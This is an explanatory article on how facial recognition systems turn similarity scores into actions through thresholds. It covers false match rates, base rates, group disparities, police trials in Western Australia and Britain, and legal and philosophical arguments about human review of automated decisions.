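# Facial recognition scores, thresholds and decisions made without human review

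## How a face becomes a score and a score becomes an action

Facial recognition software compares images of faces to confirm that someone is who they claim to be or to find out who they are. Phones use it in place of a passcode, some airlines in place of a boarding pass, and police forces to look for suspects. Research began in the 1960s with methods that could recognise up to ten faces, according to the US Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), and commercial use became widespread in the 2010s. Related software estimates something about a person, such as age or mood, from a single face.

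Facial recognition programs produce scores, and somebody has to decide how to act on them, usually by setting a threshold. If a score is above the threshold, a gate opens or an officer's device shows a notice; otherwise nothing happens. In some systems a person reviews the result before anyone acts on it, and in others nobody does. Much of the argument about the technology is about what this review adds, when it fails, and who is responsible for a mistake if nobody reviewed the result.

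### One face, from camera to action

Greg Fiumara, a researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests facial recognition software, uses phone unlocking as his example in NIST's *A Tale of Two Errors*. When a woman sets up face unlock on a new phone, she photographs her face from several angles. The phone turns those pictures into a template, a mathematical representation of her face, and stores it. The next morning she lifts the phone and it takes a new picture.

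The software first has to find a face in that picture. This step, called detection, can fail before any comparison starts. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7* (Grother, Hom and colleagues, 2021) describes how some boarding cameras at US airports in June 2019 did not trigger, while others triggered only after the passenger had moved away and come back. Failure rates also differ by skin tone. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2025 test in which some systems built on older methods detected 99.7 per cent of lighter-skinned faces but about 76 per cent of darker-skinned ones.

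If there is a face, the software straightens it and runs it through a neural network, which outputs a list of numbers called the new template (also known as an "embedding" or "feature vector"). Developers treat the method as intellectual property. Extraction can also fail. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested software that British police use and found that one photograph out of 3,513 gave no usable features (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025).

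The software then compares the new template with the stored one and produces a similarity score, a single number for how alike the two face images are. Some products compute a distance instead, where a smaller number means the images are more alike. The phone unlocks if the similarity score reaches the threshold, the score at which the system switches from one action to another.

The system's owner chooses the threshold rather than deriving it mathematically. *Face Recognition*, a set of lecture slides (Grother, 2026), describes the owner as setting it to carry out a policy. In practice, the owner often starts from the vendor's recommendation and adjusts it after tests. Grother and colleagues call this process imprecise, because error rates vary with image quality and with the people in front of the camera.

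### Whose face, and what sort of face

Unlocking a phone with a face is recognition because the software checks whose face it is. A face classifier instead estimates an attribute, such as age, from one face image without identifying the person. A supermarket till might use one to estimate whether a customer buying wine looks old enough. Classifiers also have thresholds (the shop might let through anyone whose estimated age is over 25), but they don't compare faces, so their errors are wrong estimates rather than false matches.

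In 2023 NIST split its testing programme into separate evaluations of face recognition and face analysis. Elsewhere the terms are used inconsistently. The Congressional Research Service finds no agreed definition of facial recognition and notes that vendors sometimes market classifiers under that name. Of two bills before the current US Congress, one would cover systems that infer emotion and the other only systems that establish identity. This inconsistency matters when weighing evidence, because one product's good record at matching faces is no evidence that another can judge honesty from a face.

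Facial recognition can be used for verification or identification. Unlocking a phone by face is verification. The software compares the face with one stored image, or one enrolled person, to confirm a claimed identity. Boarding an aircraft by face is usually identification. The passenger looks at a camera without giving a name, and the software compares the photograph with those of everyone expected on the flight, 420 people in simulations by Grother and colleagues.

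A search is roughly a long series of one-to-one comparisons, though Fiumara warns that real systems are more complicated. Each extra stored face is another chance for a stranger to score high. Figures from the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) suggest that, with the threshold at 55 and 18,000 faces on file, about one in 5,700 passers-by who were not on file would set off a false alert, compared with one in 57,000 with 1,800 faces on file. These rates illustrate the effect but are weak evidence of its size, because they are projected from a single run with 180,000 images and only seven false alerts, on the assumption that false alerts rise in proportion to the number of stored faces.

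### Two errors and a movable line

There are two ways to be wrong. In a false match, the system treats two different people as the same person. In a false non-match, it treats two images of one person as different people. For verification at a threshold T, the rates are:

- False match rate = different-person comparisons that score T or more, divided by all different-person comparisons.
- False non-match rate = same-person comparisons that score below T, divided by all same-person comparisons.

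NIST measures error rates by running software on millions of image pairs that it knows show either the same person or different people, then separating the scores into those two groups. The example below uses ten invented scores, five in each group.

| Score | The two images show | Threshold 0.55 | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | same person | match | match | match |
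| 0.88 | same person | match | match | match |
| 0.81 | same person | match | match | match |
| 0.77 | different people | false match | false match | no match |
| 0.74 | same person | match | match | false non-match |
| 0.62 | different people | false match | no match | no match |
| 0.58 | same person | match | false non-match | false non-match |
| 0.49 | different people | no match | no match | no match |
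| 0.35 | different people | no match | no match | no match |
| 0.21 | different people | no match | no match | no match |
| | False match rate | 2 in 5 | 1 in 5 | 0 in 5 |
| | False non-match rate | 0 in 5 | 1 in 5 | 2 in 5 |

Raising the threshold from 0.55 to 0.80 removes both false matches but locks out two rightful owners. No threshold gets all ten pairs right, because a pair of strangers scored 0.77 and a genuine pair scored only 0.74. The best threshold therefore depends on which mistake is worse. For a phone, Fiumara suggests that a good balance might be to let in one stranger in 10,000 and refuse the owner once in 100,000 attempts.

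Sometimes the scores for true and false matches don't overlap. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), same-person scores ran from 3,981 to 18,922, and the best-scoring wrong candidates from 1,077 to 3,051. Any threshold in the gap between the two ranges produced no errors on that set of images. But the photographs were mostly good, and the laboratory left out comparisons between a pair of identical twins, whose scores against each other fell in the same-person range. Poor images close the gap, and NIST (2019) found that for at least 5 per cent of images, the right person often came top of a search with a score too weak to distinguish a true match from a false one, so a human had to judge. Algorithms have improved a good deal since then.

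For searches, the false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that return someone above the threshold. The true positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are in the database that return the right person. Both rates change with the threshold and the size of the database, though the true positive rate changes much less. The share of matches that are correct depends on both rates and on how many of the people scanned are in the database.

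### Why 0.8 is not 80 per cent

A facial recognition score measures how similar two faces are. On the NEC product that police in London and South Wales use, zero is the lowest similarity and one is the highest, as Computer Weekly reported in 2023. That scale does not show how often a pair scoring 0.6 turns out to be one person, so a score of 0.8 is not a probability, although it looks like one. Official language can encourage the mistake. POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology, calls the 0.6 setting in some police systems an "accuracy threshold".

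The invented table shows how the share of matches that are correct depends on the number of strangers compared. At a threshold of 0.70, the software declares five matches and four are correct, so a match is right 80 per cent of the time. If there were a hundred times as many pairs of strangers, with the same spread of scores, there would be a hundred false matches alongside the four correct ones, and a match would be right less than 4 per cent of the time. Error rates also depend on who is being compared. At a threshold of 0.8 on the Cognitec software, the National Physical Laboratory measured false positive rates of 0.04 per cent for white subjects and 5.5 per cent for Black subjects.

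Score scales are not necessarily linear. On Corsight's scale, raising the threshold by 3.5 points roughly halves the number of false alerts, whatever the starting point. Raising it from 50 to 60 therefore cuts false alerts to about a seventh, and describing the new threshold as "20 per cent higher" doesn't show how much stricter it is.

Comparing scores between products is even worse. Grother ran two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, through four algorithms. The third column below gives the false match rate for each score, which is how often two different people would score at least that high.

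| Algorithm | Score | Different people scoring as high | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia, 2024 | 6803.72 | fewer than 1 in 2 million | strong match |
| Paravision, 2025 | 0.4118 | fewer than 1 in 2 million | strong match |
| Cogent, 2014 | 2521 | about 1 in 2 | failed match |
| NEC, 2014 | 0.562 | 1 in 500 | failed match |

Each facial recognition algorithm scores faces on its own scale, so scores from different algorithms can't be compared directly. A score of 0.4118 from Paravision's algorithm is much stronger evidence of a match than 0.562 from NEC's, and 2521 from Cogent's is almost no evidence. POST writes that thresholds lie between 0 and 1, which is true of some products but not of Corsight's or Idemia's. To compare algorithms fairly, NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives each one its own threshold, set so that 3 in 100,000 comparisons of different people would pass as matches.

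### Who looks before anything happens

Human review means that a person examines the system's output before it takes effect and has the power to reject it. Organisations include or omit this review in four main ways. The same software can support all four, so the organisation chooses which to use.

In the simplest arrangement, which Grother calls "lights out", the action follows automatically from the score. At the aircraft gate, the passenger boards if her best match clears the threshold, and the system identifies her as that person even if the match is wrong. If it refuses her, airline staff are normally close by and can check her passport. But Grother and colleagues note that a failure to extract features may lead to a silent rejection, after which she may just try again, and staff may never know. At a gate with no staff, only the person refused is there to notice.

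A wrongful acceptance is even harder to notice, because the person who benefits has no reason to complain and the gate staff don't normally see the list of candidates. Staff may discover it when the passenger count is wrong, or when the traveller whose identity was used arrives and can't board. Wrongful acceptances occurred during the 2019 airport visits, when cameras picked up airline employees standing near the gate and matched them to passengers.

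The errors that people report depend on the system's purpose. A casino that searches for barred gamblers expects most customers not to be on its list. A customer wrongly matched to the list will protest, but a barred gambler whom the system misses will keep quiet.

In a second arrangement, a person confirms an alert. Police use this for live facial recognition, which scans passers-by and compares them with a watchlist, the stored faces that the system looks for. When a face scores above the threshold against a watchlist entry, the system alerts officers near the camera, who decide what to do. They have a chance to catch every false alert because the person is in front of them. Whether they do is a question for experiments on how readily people defer to machines. However, officers can't catch a miss. If the threshold is 55 and a wanted man scores 54, the system sends no alert, and since it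 automatically deletes images that match no one, as POST explains, nobody can go back later and find him.

In the third arrangement, a person picks from a candidate list, the ranked set of possible matches that a search returns. This is typical of retrospective facial recognition, in which police search a stored image after an event. The National Physical Laboratory assumed lists of up to 200 faces for such searches, and up to six when an officer photographs someone in the street and searches from a phone. There may be no threshold. Grother gives an example in which the top two candidates score 3.142 and 2.998. An examiner who reviews the top eight candidates sees both, while one who reviews only scores above 3.0 sees only the first.

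A list of the highest-scoring faces can include a true match that a threshold would have excluded. But a search without a threshold always returns faces, even when the person sought is not in the database and every face on the list is wrong. The examiner has to be willing to answer "none of these" while looking at the closest lookalikes the software could find among perhaps millions of people. The examiner also won't see a true match that ranks too low to make the list.

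In the fourth arrangement, a person decides after independent enquiries. This is the official procedure for the UK's Police National Database, where police make around 25,000 face searches a month against some 19 million custody images. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec test, a trained operator first assesses the returned images. An investigating officer then reviews any match and must look for corroboration before acting on it. The search result counts as intelligence, not evidence.

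That account describes what officers should do, but it doesn't establish how often they do it. It also combines two different safeguards, review by a second officer and evidence from elsewhere. A second officer who looks at the same two photographs adds an opinion but no new information, and if two men look alike, both officers may be wrong for the same reason as the software. Evidence from elsewhere, such as a work rota that puts the suspect in another city, can expose that kind of false match, but not a miss, because nobody investigates someone the search didn't return.

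## What a threshold decides: costs, base rates and groups

An officer who stops the wrong man wastes the man's time and may frighten him, but letting a wanted man walk past may leave somebody in danger. Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, gives a rule for setting the threshold by weighing these two mistakes against each other.

### The price of each mistake

Let p be the probability that a match is right. Stopping the man carries an expected loss of (1 − p) × L_false, where L_false is the loss from acting on a wrong match. Letting him pass carries an expected loss of p × L_miss, where L_miss is the loss from failing to act on a right one. Stopping him is the cheaper choice when p × L_miss is greater than (1 − p) × L_false, which rearranges to:

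p > L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

*Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of the field, works through an example in which a false positive is four times as bad as a false negative, so the threshold is 4/(4+1), or 0.8. If missing a wanted man is nine times as bad as stopping a stranger, the threshold drops to 0.1, and officers should stop people who are probably not the person they want. Similarly, Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

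Each loss is how much more the wrong action would cost than the right one when dealing with the same person. Elkan warns that it is easy to measure costs from different starting points without noticing. For example, a shop might count a prevented £50 theft as a gain from stopping a thief, then count the same £50 again as a loss from missing one. This doubles L_miss, so the shop will stop too many people.

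The right threshold also varies from case to case. In Elkan's card example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 in customer annoyance, while refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20. Approving a legitimate payment earns the bank 2 per cent of the amount, while approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $10 payment once the probability of fraud passes 40 per cent, but a $1,000 payment at just under 4 per cent. A police watchlist may include both missing children and people who skipped a court date, and a single threshold ignores the difference between them.

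Rob Watts, president of the developer Corsight AI, told the trade site Biometric Update that a shopping mall with 40 million visitors a year wants alerts only when the system is very certain, while police hunting an armed murderer would look at footage even if the algorithm was "only 90 percent sure" (*Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers*).

*Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) notes that the possible decisions can include abstaining, and one way to abstain is to pass the case to a person instead of acting or doing nothing. Suppose a human check has a loss of c and always gives the right answer. Checking then has the lowest expected loss when p lies between c / L_miss and 1 − c / L_false. If both errors have a loss of 100 and a check has a loss of 5, the system should act alone when p is above 95 per cent, do nothing when it is below 5 per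 cent and send everything in between to a person. If a check has a loss of 50 or more, checking never reduces the expected loss. A checker who makes mistakes is worth less than this calculation suggests, and experiments are needed to measure how much less.

### From a score to a probability

The cost rule needs a probability, and the software supplies a similarity score. Getting from one to the other takes two more numbers. One is the prior, the probability that the match is right before anyone looks at the face. For a camera in the street, the base rate is the natural choice. The other is the likelihood ratio: how often a score occurs when the person is on the list, divided by how often it occurs when the person is not. Bayes' theorem joins them:

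odds after seeing the score = likelihood ratio × odds before seeing it

Suppose a score of about 0.64 turns up in 2 of every 100 searches of people on the list and in 1 of every 100,000 searches of people who aren't. The score is then 2,000 times as likely for someone on the list, which is its likelihood ratio. If one passer-by in 1,000 is on the list, the odds that a given passer-by is on it are 1 to 999 before the search and about 2 to 1 after this score, so the match is 67 per cent likely to be right. If one in 10,000 is on the list, a match with the same score is only 17 per cent likely to be right.

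Brümmer and de Villiers (2013), in *The BOSARIS Toolkit*, a guide to software for speaker recognition, put the costs and the prior into one test. With π as the prior, a system should accept a match if:

likelihood ratio ≥ (L_false / L_miss) × (1 − π) / π

If a false match and a missed match do equal harm, and the prior probability of a true match is one in 10,000, the evidence must be at least 9,999 times as likely under a true match as under a false one to justify accepting the match.

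All this assumes that the system is calibrated, so that, for example, 80 per cent of the matches it rates at 80 per cent are right. Brümmer and de Villiers write that raw scores generally aren't calibrated, and that applying the theoretical threshold to them directly usually produces poor decisions. A developer can calibrate a system by running it on pairs whose true answers are known and working out what likelihood ratio each score corresponds to. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) describes another remedy, which is to leave the scores alone and tune the threshold on data. A threshold tuned this way suits the costs and base rate that the developer assumed, and needs retuning when they change.

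Poor calibration can cancel the benefit of a well-chosen threshold. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives a medical screening example in which a missed illness costs twice as much as a false alarm, so the right threshold is a one-third chance of illness. One group of patients has a 40 per cent chance of being ill. A "more likely than not" rule would not flag them, but the one-third threshold does, which helps cut the expected cost per patient by 17.4 per cent. An overconfident model puts their chance at 22.9 per cent, below the threshold, so it flags none of them and the saving is lost.

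Brümmer and de Villiers propose judging whether a system is worth having by comparing it with a "default system" that gives every comparison a likelihood ratio of 1, whatever the evidence, so that decisions rest on the prior alone. A badly calibrated system can do worse than this default, in which case it is better not to use it.

Calibration is hard when the people sought are rare, as they are in most watchlist searches. In 2010 NIST made its speaker recognition evaluation much stricter, moving from the equivalent of about one target in eleven to one in a thousand. Brümmer and de Villiers recall that participants were at first "at a loss as to how to calibrate their systems". They recommend a data set big enough for the system to make at least 30 errors of each kind. A good system makes few false matches, so this takes a very large number of comparisons.

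Test results also have to be adjusted for the place where the system is used, and Elkan proves a formula for doing this. Suppose a certain score means a 99 per cent chance of a match in a laboratory test where half the image pairs are genuine. In a crowd where one person in 1,000 is on the list, the same score means a 9 per cent chance. If one person in 10,000 is on the list, the chance is about 1 per cent. The formula assumes that only the base rate has changed. That assumption fails on a dark street, because the darkness also changes the scores.

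### When the wanted person is rare

A hypothetical camera scans a million passers-by. It detects 90 per cent of those on the watchlist and gives a false alert for one in every 10,000 people who aren't on it.

| Share of passers-by on the list | People on the list | Correct alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 47% |
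| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |

The camera performs identically in all three rows, so an alert always has a likelihood ratio of 9,000 (0.9 divided by 0.0001). Only the crowd differs. If wrongly stopping someone and missing someone were equally bad, officers with no other information should act on an alert only in the top row.

A police force that moves its camera van from a street where many wanted people pass to one where few do should expect a larger share of its alerts to be wrong, even if the software, threshold and lighting stay the same. A longer watchlist lowers that share by putting more passers-by on the list, but raises it by giving everyone else more faces to resemble.

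### Two honest error rates from Western Australia

Police in Western Australia ran a live facial recognition trial from 22 June to 31 October 2026, with 100 deployments at 43 locations. The cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and generated 292 alerts, 9 of them incorrect, according to Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*. The force publishes an error rate of 0.00065 per cent, which is the number of incorrect alerts divided by the number of scans. As a share of all alerts, incorrect alerts made up 3.1 per cent.

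The figures for the first three months show the same contrast. The force reported 905,117 scans, 209 alerts and 8 errors, according to Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia*. The errors amounted to 0.0009 per cent of scans but 3.8 per cent of alerts.

Both rates are correct. A shopper who wonders how likely the van is to mistake her for someone else needs the rate per scan, while an officer looking at an alert needs the rate per alert, which is thousands of times higher. *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, argues that police should report both rates, along with what officers did next.

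The rate of wrong alerts per scan is a poor guide to how good a system is, because almost everyone who walks past a camera is not on the list. If a tenth as many listed people had walked past the Western Australian vans, there would have been about 28 correct alerts and 9 wrong ones. About a quarter of all alerts would have been wrong, but the rate per scan would still have been 0.00065 per cent. Essex Police in England reported one wrong alert in 383,356 scans, which produced 61 alerts in all. Biometric Update gave this as 99.9997 per cent accuracy, but a camera that never raised an alert would have scored 100 per cent on the same measure.

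Nine errors are also few to base a rate on, and Brümmer and de Villiers recommend at least 30. If the errors were independent, the long-run share of wrong alerts could plausibly be between about 1.5 and 6 per cent. Neither rate covers misses, which are people on the list who walked past without setting off an alert. The trial's results don't include the number of misses, so nobody can work out from them whether the threshold sensibly balanced misses against wrong alerts.

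The police commissioner, Col Blanch, said that none of the nine people was arrested and that each case led to a conversation, according to Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026). On that account, L_false was small, at least in these nine cases. Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia rejected the force's error rate and proposed counting how many of the 122 people arrested are convicted. If half were not, he said, the error rate would be 50 per cent. But convictions don't measure the accuracy of the match, because the software only identifies people, and a court may acquit someone it identified correctly. They would be useful for judging what the arrests achieved, which is closer to L_miss.

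### More faces on file, more chances to be wrong

The false match rate (FMR) applies to one comparison. If a search compares a stranger's face with N stored images, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is:

1 − (1 − FMR)^N

For a false match rate of one in a million, the formula gives:

| Stored images | Chance that a stranger matches at least one |
|---|---|
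| 1,800 | 0.2% |
| 18,000 | 1.8% |
| 180,000 | 16% |
| 1,800,000 | 83% |

To bring the chance back down to one in 10,000 with 180,000 images, the organisation would need a threshold at which only about one comparison in 1.8 billion goes wrong. Partly for this reason, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advises organisations in *How do we process biometric data fairly?* to keep the database as small as possible.

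Independence is a convenient assumption but often false. Brümmer and de Villiers question in a footnote whether different scores from the same speaker are independent. With faces, the assumption can fail in several ways, which don't all change the result in the same direction.

If a police database holds ten photographs of one man, a stranger who resembles him tends to match several of them, so the ten photographs add less risk of a false match than photographs of ten different people would. Some faces may also resemble many others. Suppose one person in ten has a false match rate of ten in a million and nobody else ever matches falsely. The average rate is still one in a million, but the overall chance of a false match against 180,000 images is about 8 per cent, compared with 16 per cent if everyone had the same rate. For the tenth who can match falsely, the chance is 83 per cent, and they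 may set off an alert every time they walk past.

Other failures make the formula underestimate the risk. A laboratory may measure the false match rate on random pairs of people, who often differ in age and sex. If a watchlist consists mostly of young men, a young man who walks past the camera will resemble the people on it more than two random people resemble each other. A relative of someone on the list is a more extreme case. A test with the actual list and cameras is better evidence than the formula, which is mainly useful for showing how fast the risk can grow.

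### One threshold, several error rates

The distribution of scores can differ between groups. If pairs of strangers from one group tend to score higher than pairs from another, a larger share of those pairs will pass the same threshold. Biometric Update's *NSW Police abandons Cognitec's facial recognition* describes an old Cognitec algorithm that misidentified West Africans almost seven times as often as Europeans in a NIST test.

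Suppose the earlier camera has such a gap and scans a crowd in which one person in 1,000 in each group is on the list. It detects 90 per cent of listed people in both groups, but it falsely flags one unlisted person in 10,000 in group A and seven in 10,000 in group B. An alert is then right 90 per cent of the time for group A and 56 per cent of the time for group B. If the cost rule requires alerts to be right 80 per cent of the time, officers should act on group A's alerts but not on group B's, even when the scores are the same.

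The best argument for group-specific thresholds follows from the cost rule, which sets the threshold at a probability. If the same score corresponds to different probabilities in two groups, a common score threshold holds them to different standards of evidence. A higher threshold for group B would also give its innocent members the same risk of a false alert as everyone else.

There are several arguments against setting a separate threshold for each group. The system would have to run a face classifier for ethnicity, sex or age on every passer-by before it could choose a threshold, and the classifier would make mistakes. Police would also be sorting a whole crowd by race, even though the aim is to treat people fairly. Discrimination law may also restrict setting different rules for different ethnic groups. And it isn't clear how narrowly to define the groups. The highest false match rate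 for that Cognitec algorithm was among West African women aged 65 to 99, so a threshold set for West Africans as a whole would still be too low for them.

Raising the threshold for group B would replace one unequal burden with another, because the system would miss more of the group's wanted or missing people and, at a gate or on a phone, lock out more of its rightful users.

If group B makes up a disproportionate share of the watchlist, its members have a higher prior probability of being on it, so the rule that minimises expected loss requires less evidence against them. With a base rate of one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, about a tenth of the likelihood ratio is enough. Police would then stop innocent people in group B on a weaker resemblance because other members of the group are on the list. An organisation can avoid this by correcting the likelihood ratio for each group while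 using the same prior for everybody. That no longer minimises the total expected loss, but it may well be fairer.

Western Australia's police instead set one high threshold for everyone. Their *Equality Impact Assessment* (2026) calls this a "universal technical mitigation" and bases the level on British police experience and laboratory advice. A high threshold can make false alerts rare in every group without sorting faces. But one group's rate could still be seven times another's, and the system will miss more people who are on the watchlist. The force promised to monitor alerts and arrests by ethnicity and to review the threshold if the results were disproportionate. For a live watchlist, this seems more defensible than sorting the crowd, provided that somebody publishes the results by group. A better algorithm or better images would help more than either policy, because they can reduce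 both false alerts and misses.

### What a yes or no throws away

With a threshold of 0.64, scores of 0.641 and 0.95 produce the same alert. *Explainable Model-Agnostic Similarity and Confidence in Face Verification* (2022) treats a result close to the threshold as uncertain and proposes showing a confidence score next to the yes or no. The Western Australian officers had the similarity score to consider, but people may not use such scores well. In earlier British trials, officers were more likely to assume the algorithm was right when the score was higher, according to Biometric Update's *Cops made poor training wheels for AI in UK face biometrics*, which reports on a criminology study.

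A threshold also does not account for image quality. The same score may correspond to a different likelihood ratio if the photograph is blurred rather than sharp. *Calibration of score based likelihood ratio estimation*, a study of forensic face comparison, found that calibration performed better across three public sets of photographs when it included image quality than when it used the score alone.

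A fixed threshold also excludes every fact that isn't in the image. Suppose an alert has a 47 per cent chance of being right, as in the middle row of the earlier table, and the officer notices that the man is much taller than the height on file. If such a discrepancy is 20 times as likely with the wrong man as with the right one, the chance drops to about 4 per cent. If the wanted man is in prison, it drops to zero. This sort of evidence is easy to include using Bayes' theorem, but someone has to collect it and be free to act on it.

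Automating the decision therefore moves human discretion to an earlier stage, when someone sets the threshold. That person decides for everyone scanned, usually without seeing any of them. The ICO tells organisations not to assume that a default setting is best and to choose a threshold that fits the effect on people, the context, the safeguards and whether the system decides alone. This guidance allows a wide range of thresholds. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* reports that an immigration trial at the Welsh port of Holyhead in November 2025 had a target false alert rate of 0.1 per cent. The cameras scanned about 7,500 faces and produced no false alerts. Applied to every scan in Western Australia, the same target would have allowed about 1,380 false alerts instead of 9.

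People who want more leads have reason to push for a looser threshold. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that British police forces successfully lobbied for a search system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

Any threshold implies a view of how bad a false stop is compared with a miss, even if nobody has written it down. Outsiders can't work out that view from the share of alerts that turn out to be right, because that share averages over strong and marginal matches, and the view depends on the matches that only just reach the threshold. They would need the threshold, the likelihood ratio at that score and the base rate. Western Australia's police describe their threshold as "conservative" without giving its value. A superintendent or more senior officer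 must approve each deployment after considering its necessity, its location and the categories of people on the list. The force's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) assigns "system configuration" to technical staff.

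## What human judgment is supposed to add, and the case for leaving it out

A reviewer, unlike whoever sets the threshold, decides about one person at a time, usually after the software has picked that person out. The Stack reported that William Webster, the UK's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, wants new rules on facial recognition to keep human judgment authoritative and to stop police from automatically acting on a computer's output. Lawyers and philosophers have tried to explain what that judgment adds, and some of their explanations don't require a person to look at every match.

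### Cases the rule didn't foresee

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, starts from individual justice, the idea that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve this idea. Software trained on past cases generalises from them, and it still does so when more data gives it finer categories. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, similarly objects that predictive algorithms in courts rely on patterns across a population, whereas law has traditionally relied on careful evaluation of the individual.

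The argument applies most directly to face classifiers. A supermarket till that estimates a customer's age from other people's appearance at various ages may block a wine sale to a 31-year-old who looks young. A cashier can check her driving licence instead.

The argument from individual justice applies less well to face matching. Whether the man at the camera is the man in the stored photograph is a question of fact, and considering his merits doesn't help answer it. Individual justice matters afterwards, when someone decides what to do about him. Suppose a camera correctly recognises a man who missed a court date as he carries an injured child into a hospital. Arresting him on the spot may still be wrong, and no threshold can be set to account for the child.

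Binns treats individual justice as separate from consistency and from non-discrimination, and the three can conflict. For example, an officer who lets the father go treats him better than the next man wanted for the same thing. Binns also warns that people may get unequal access to human judgment. If an airline staffs the gates for its expensive flights and automates the rest, a passenger whom the software wrongly refuses can show her passport to a member of staff only if she bought an expensive ticket.

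### Notice, reasons and a hearing

In US administrative law, an agency that decides about one person must give that person notice and a chance to be heard, while an agency that makes a general rule must normally let the public take part. Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, argues that automated systems both decide individual cases and make rules, without the safeguards for either. Programmers inevitably alter a rule when they turn it into code, and the public, elected officials and courts can't review the change. The person affected doesn't get meaningful notice, and if she gets a hearing, the hearing officer tends to presume that the computer is infallible.

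Suppose the law lets police stop anyone they have good reason to believe is wanted, and a technician implements that as a facial recognition threshold of 0.64. That number now determines what "good reason" means for everyone who walks past the camera. Lowering it to 0.60 may need no vote or announcement. A man then stopped because he scored 0.61 may never learn that software picked him out, in which case he can't argue that the score was weak evidence.

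Individual hearings are also a poor way to find faults in software. US courts use a cost-benefit test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about disability benefits, to decide how much procedure a person is owed. Citron considers the test ill-suited to automated systems, because deciphering one has a high fixed cost while the benefit builds up over many corrected decisions. If it costs $100,000 to discover why the software misjudged one man, his case alone will rarely justify the expense, though the cost is only $20 per person if the same fault affects 5,000 people.

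Citron therefore proposes an inquisitorial model of quality control, in which officials look for faults themselves instead of relying on each person to challenge the system. This is probably a better remedy for a badly chosen threshold than having a person review every decision, since a reviewer who sees one alert at a time has little chance of noticing a pattern. Her argument concerns government agencies. A shop that bans a customer isn't bound by constitutional due process, although other laws may apply.

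### Knowing enough, and controlling enough, to be responsible

Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people can justly be held responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives. With an ordinary product such as a candle, the user is responsible if he burns his house down while using it properly, and the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes. Machines that learn while in use fit neither case. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this and the operator didn't command it, so blaming either seems unfair, a situation Matthias calls a responsibility gap.

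Matthias rejects the obvious remedy of having an expert check every output and take responsibility for it. In a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist, he writes that nobody would need the machine if an expert were available to check every diagnosis. The same is true of unlocking a phone, but not of a live watchlist. The Western Australian cameras produced about three alerts per deployment, which an officer would have had plenty of time to check, even though no officer could have compared every passer-by with the watchlist.

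Matthias's argument is also weaker for software that stays the same between updates. A laboratory can test a fixed version of a face recognition algorithm, so police can know roughly how often it fails, though not which alerts will be false. Matthias doesn't think statistical knowledge settles who is responsible. He notes that even if 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance, errors are still possible. This seems too strict, because somebody who knows the error rate and still chooses the threshold has chosen a risk for other people, and can be held responsible for that choice without having foreseen who would be harmed.

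Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, ask what kind of control would close such a gap. They write mainly about weapons. Having a person present isn't enough, because that person might do no more than press a button by reflex when a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts on which those reasons depend.
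- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand both what it is capable of and that others may legitimately hold them to account for its effects.

One example used to illustrate tracking is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It gave correct answers until someone showed it a photograph of a husky in snow. Face recognition software would have the same defect if it gave two photographs a higher similarity score because the same police camera took both.

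Tracing can fail even when everybody means well. In their example, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. The same could easily happen in a shop. The developer's engineers may know that a dim doorway makes the scores unreliable, while the manager who answers for wrongful stops believes that a score of 0.8 means an 80 per cent chance that the match is correct.

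Neither condition requires a person at the moment of decision. A border official might satisfy both by understanding the error rates, choosing the threshold and lighting, and providing a staffed desk for people whom an automatic gate refuses, even if nobody watches the gate. A system can be under human control in this sense and still be bad. If the British forces that lobbied for a biased search tool understood what the bias would do, they controlled the tool and are responsible for the results.

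### What the software does better

The first argument for leaving the reviewer out is consistency. Software gives the same pair of images the same score every time, whereas two officers may disagree about the pair, and one officer may change his mind by the end of a shift. A laboratory can test the software on millions of pairs before anyone uses it, and the operator can log every score. An officer may leave no record of why he stopped one man and ignored another. If testers find that an algorithm treats one ethnic group worse, the developer can try to correct it for every user at once, but police managers have to find and correct prejudice officer by officer. Even Green (2021), a critic of how governments use algorithms, acknowledges that people sometimes override algorithms in biased and harmful ways.

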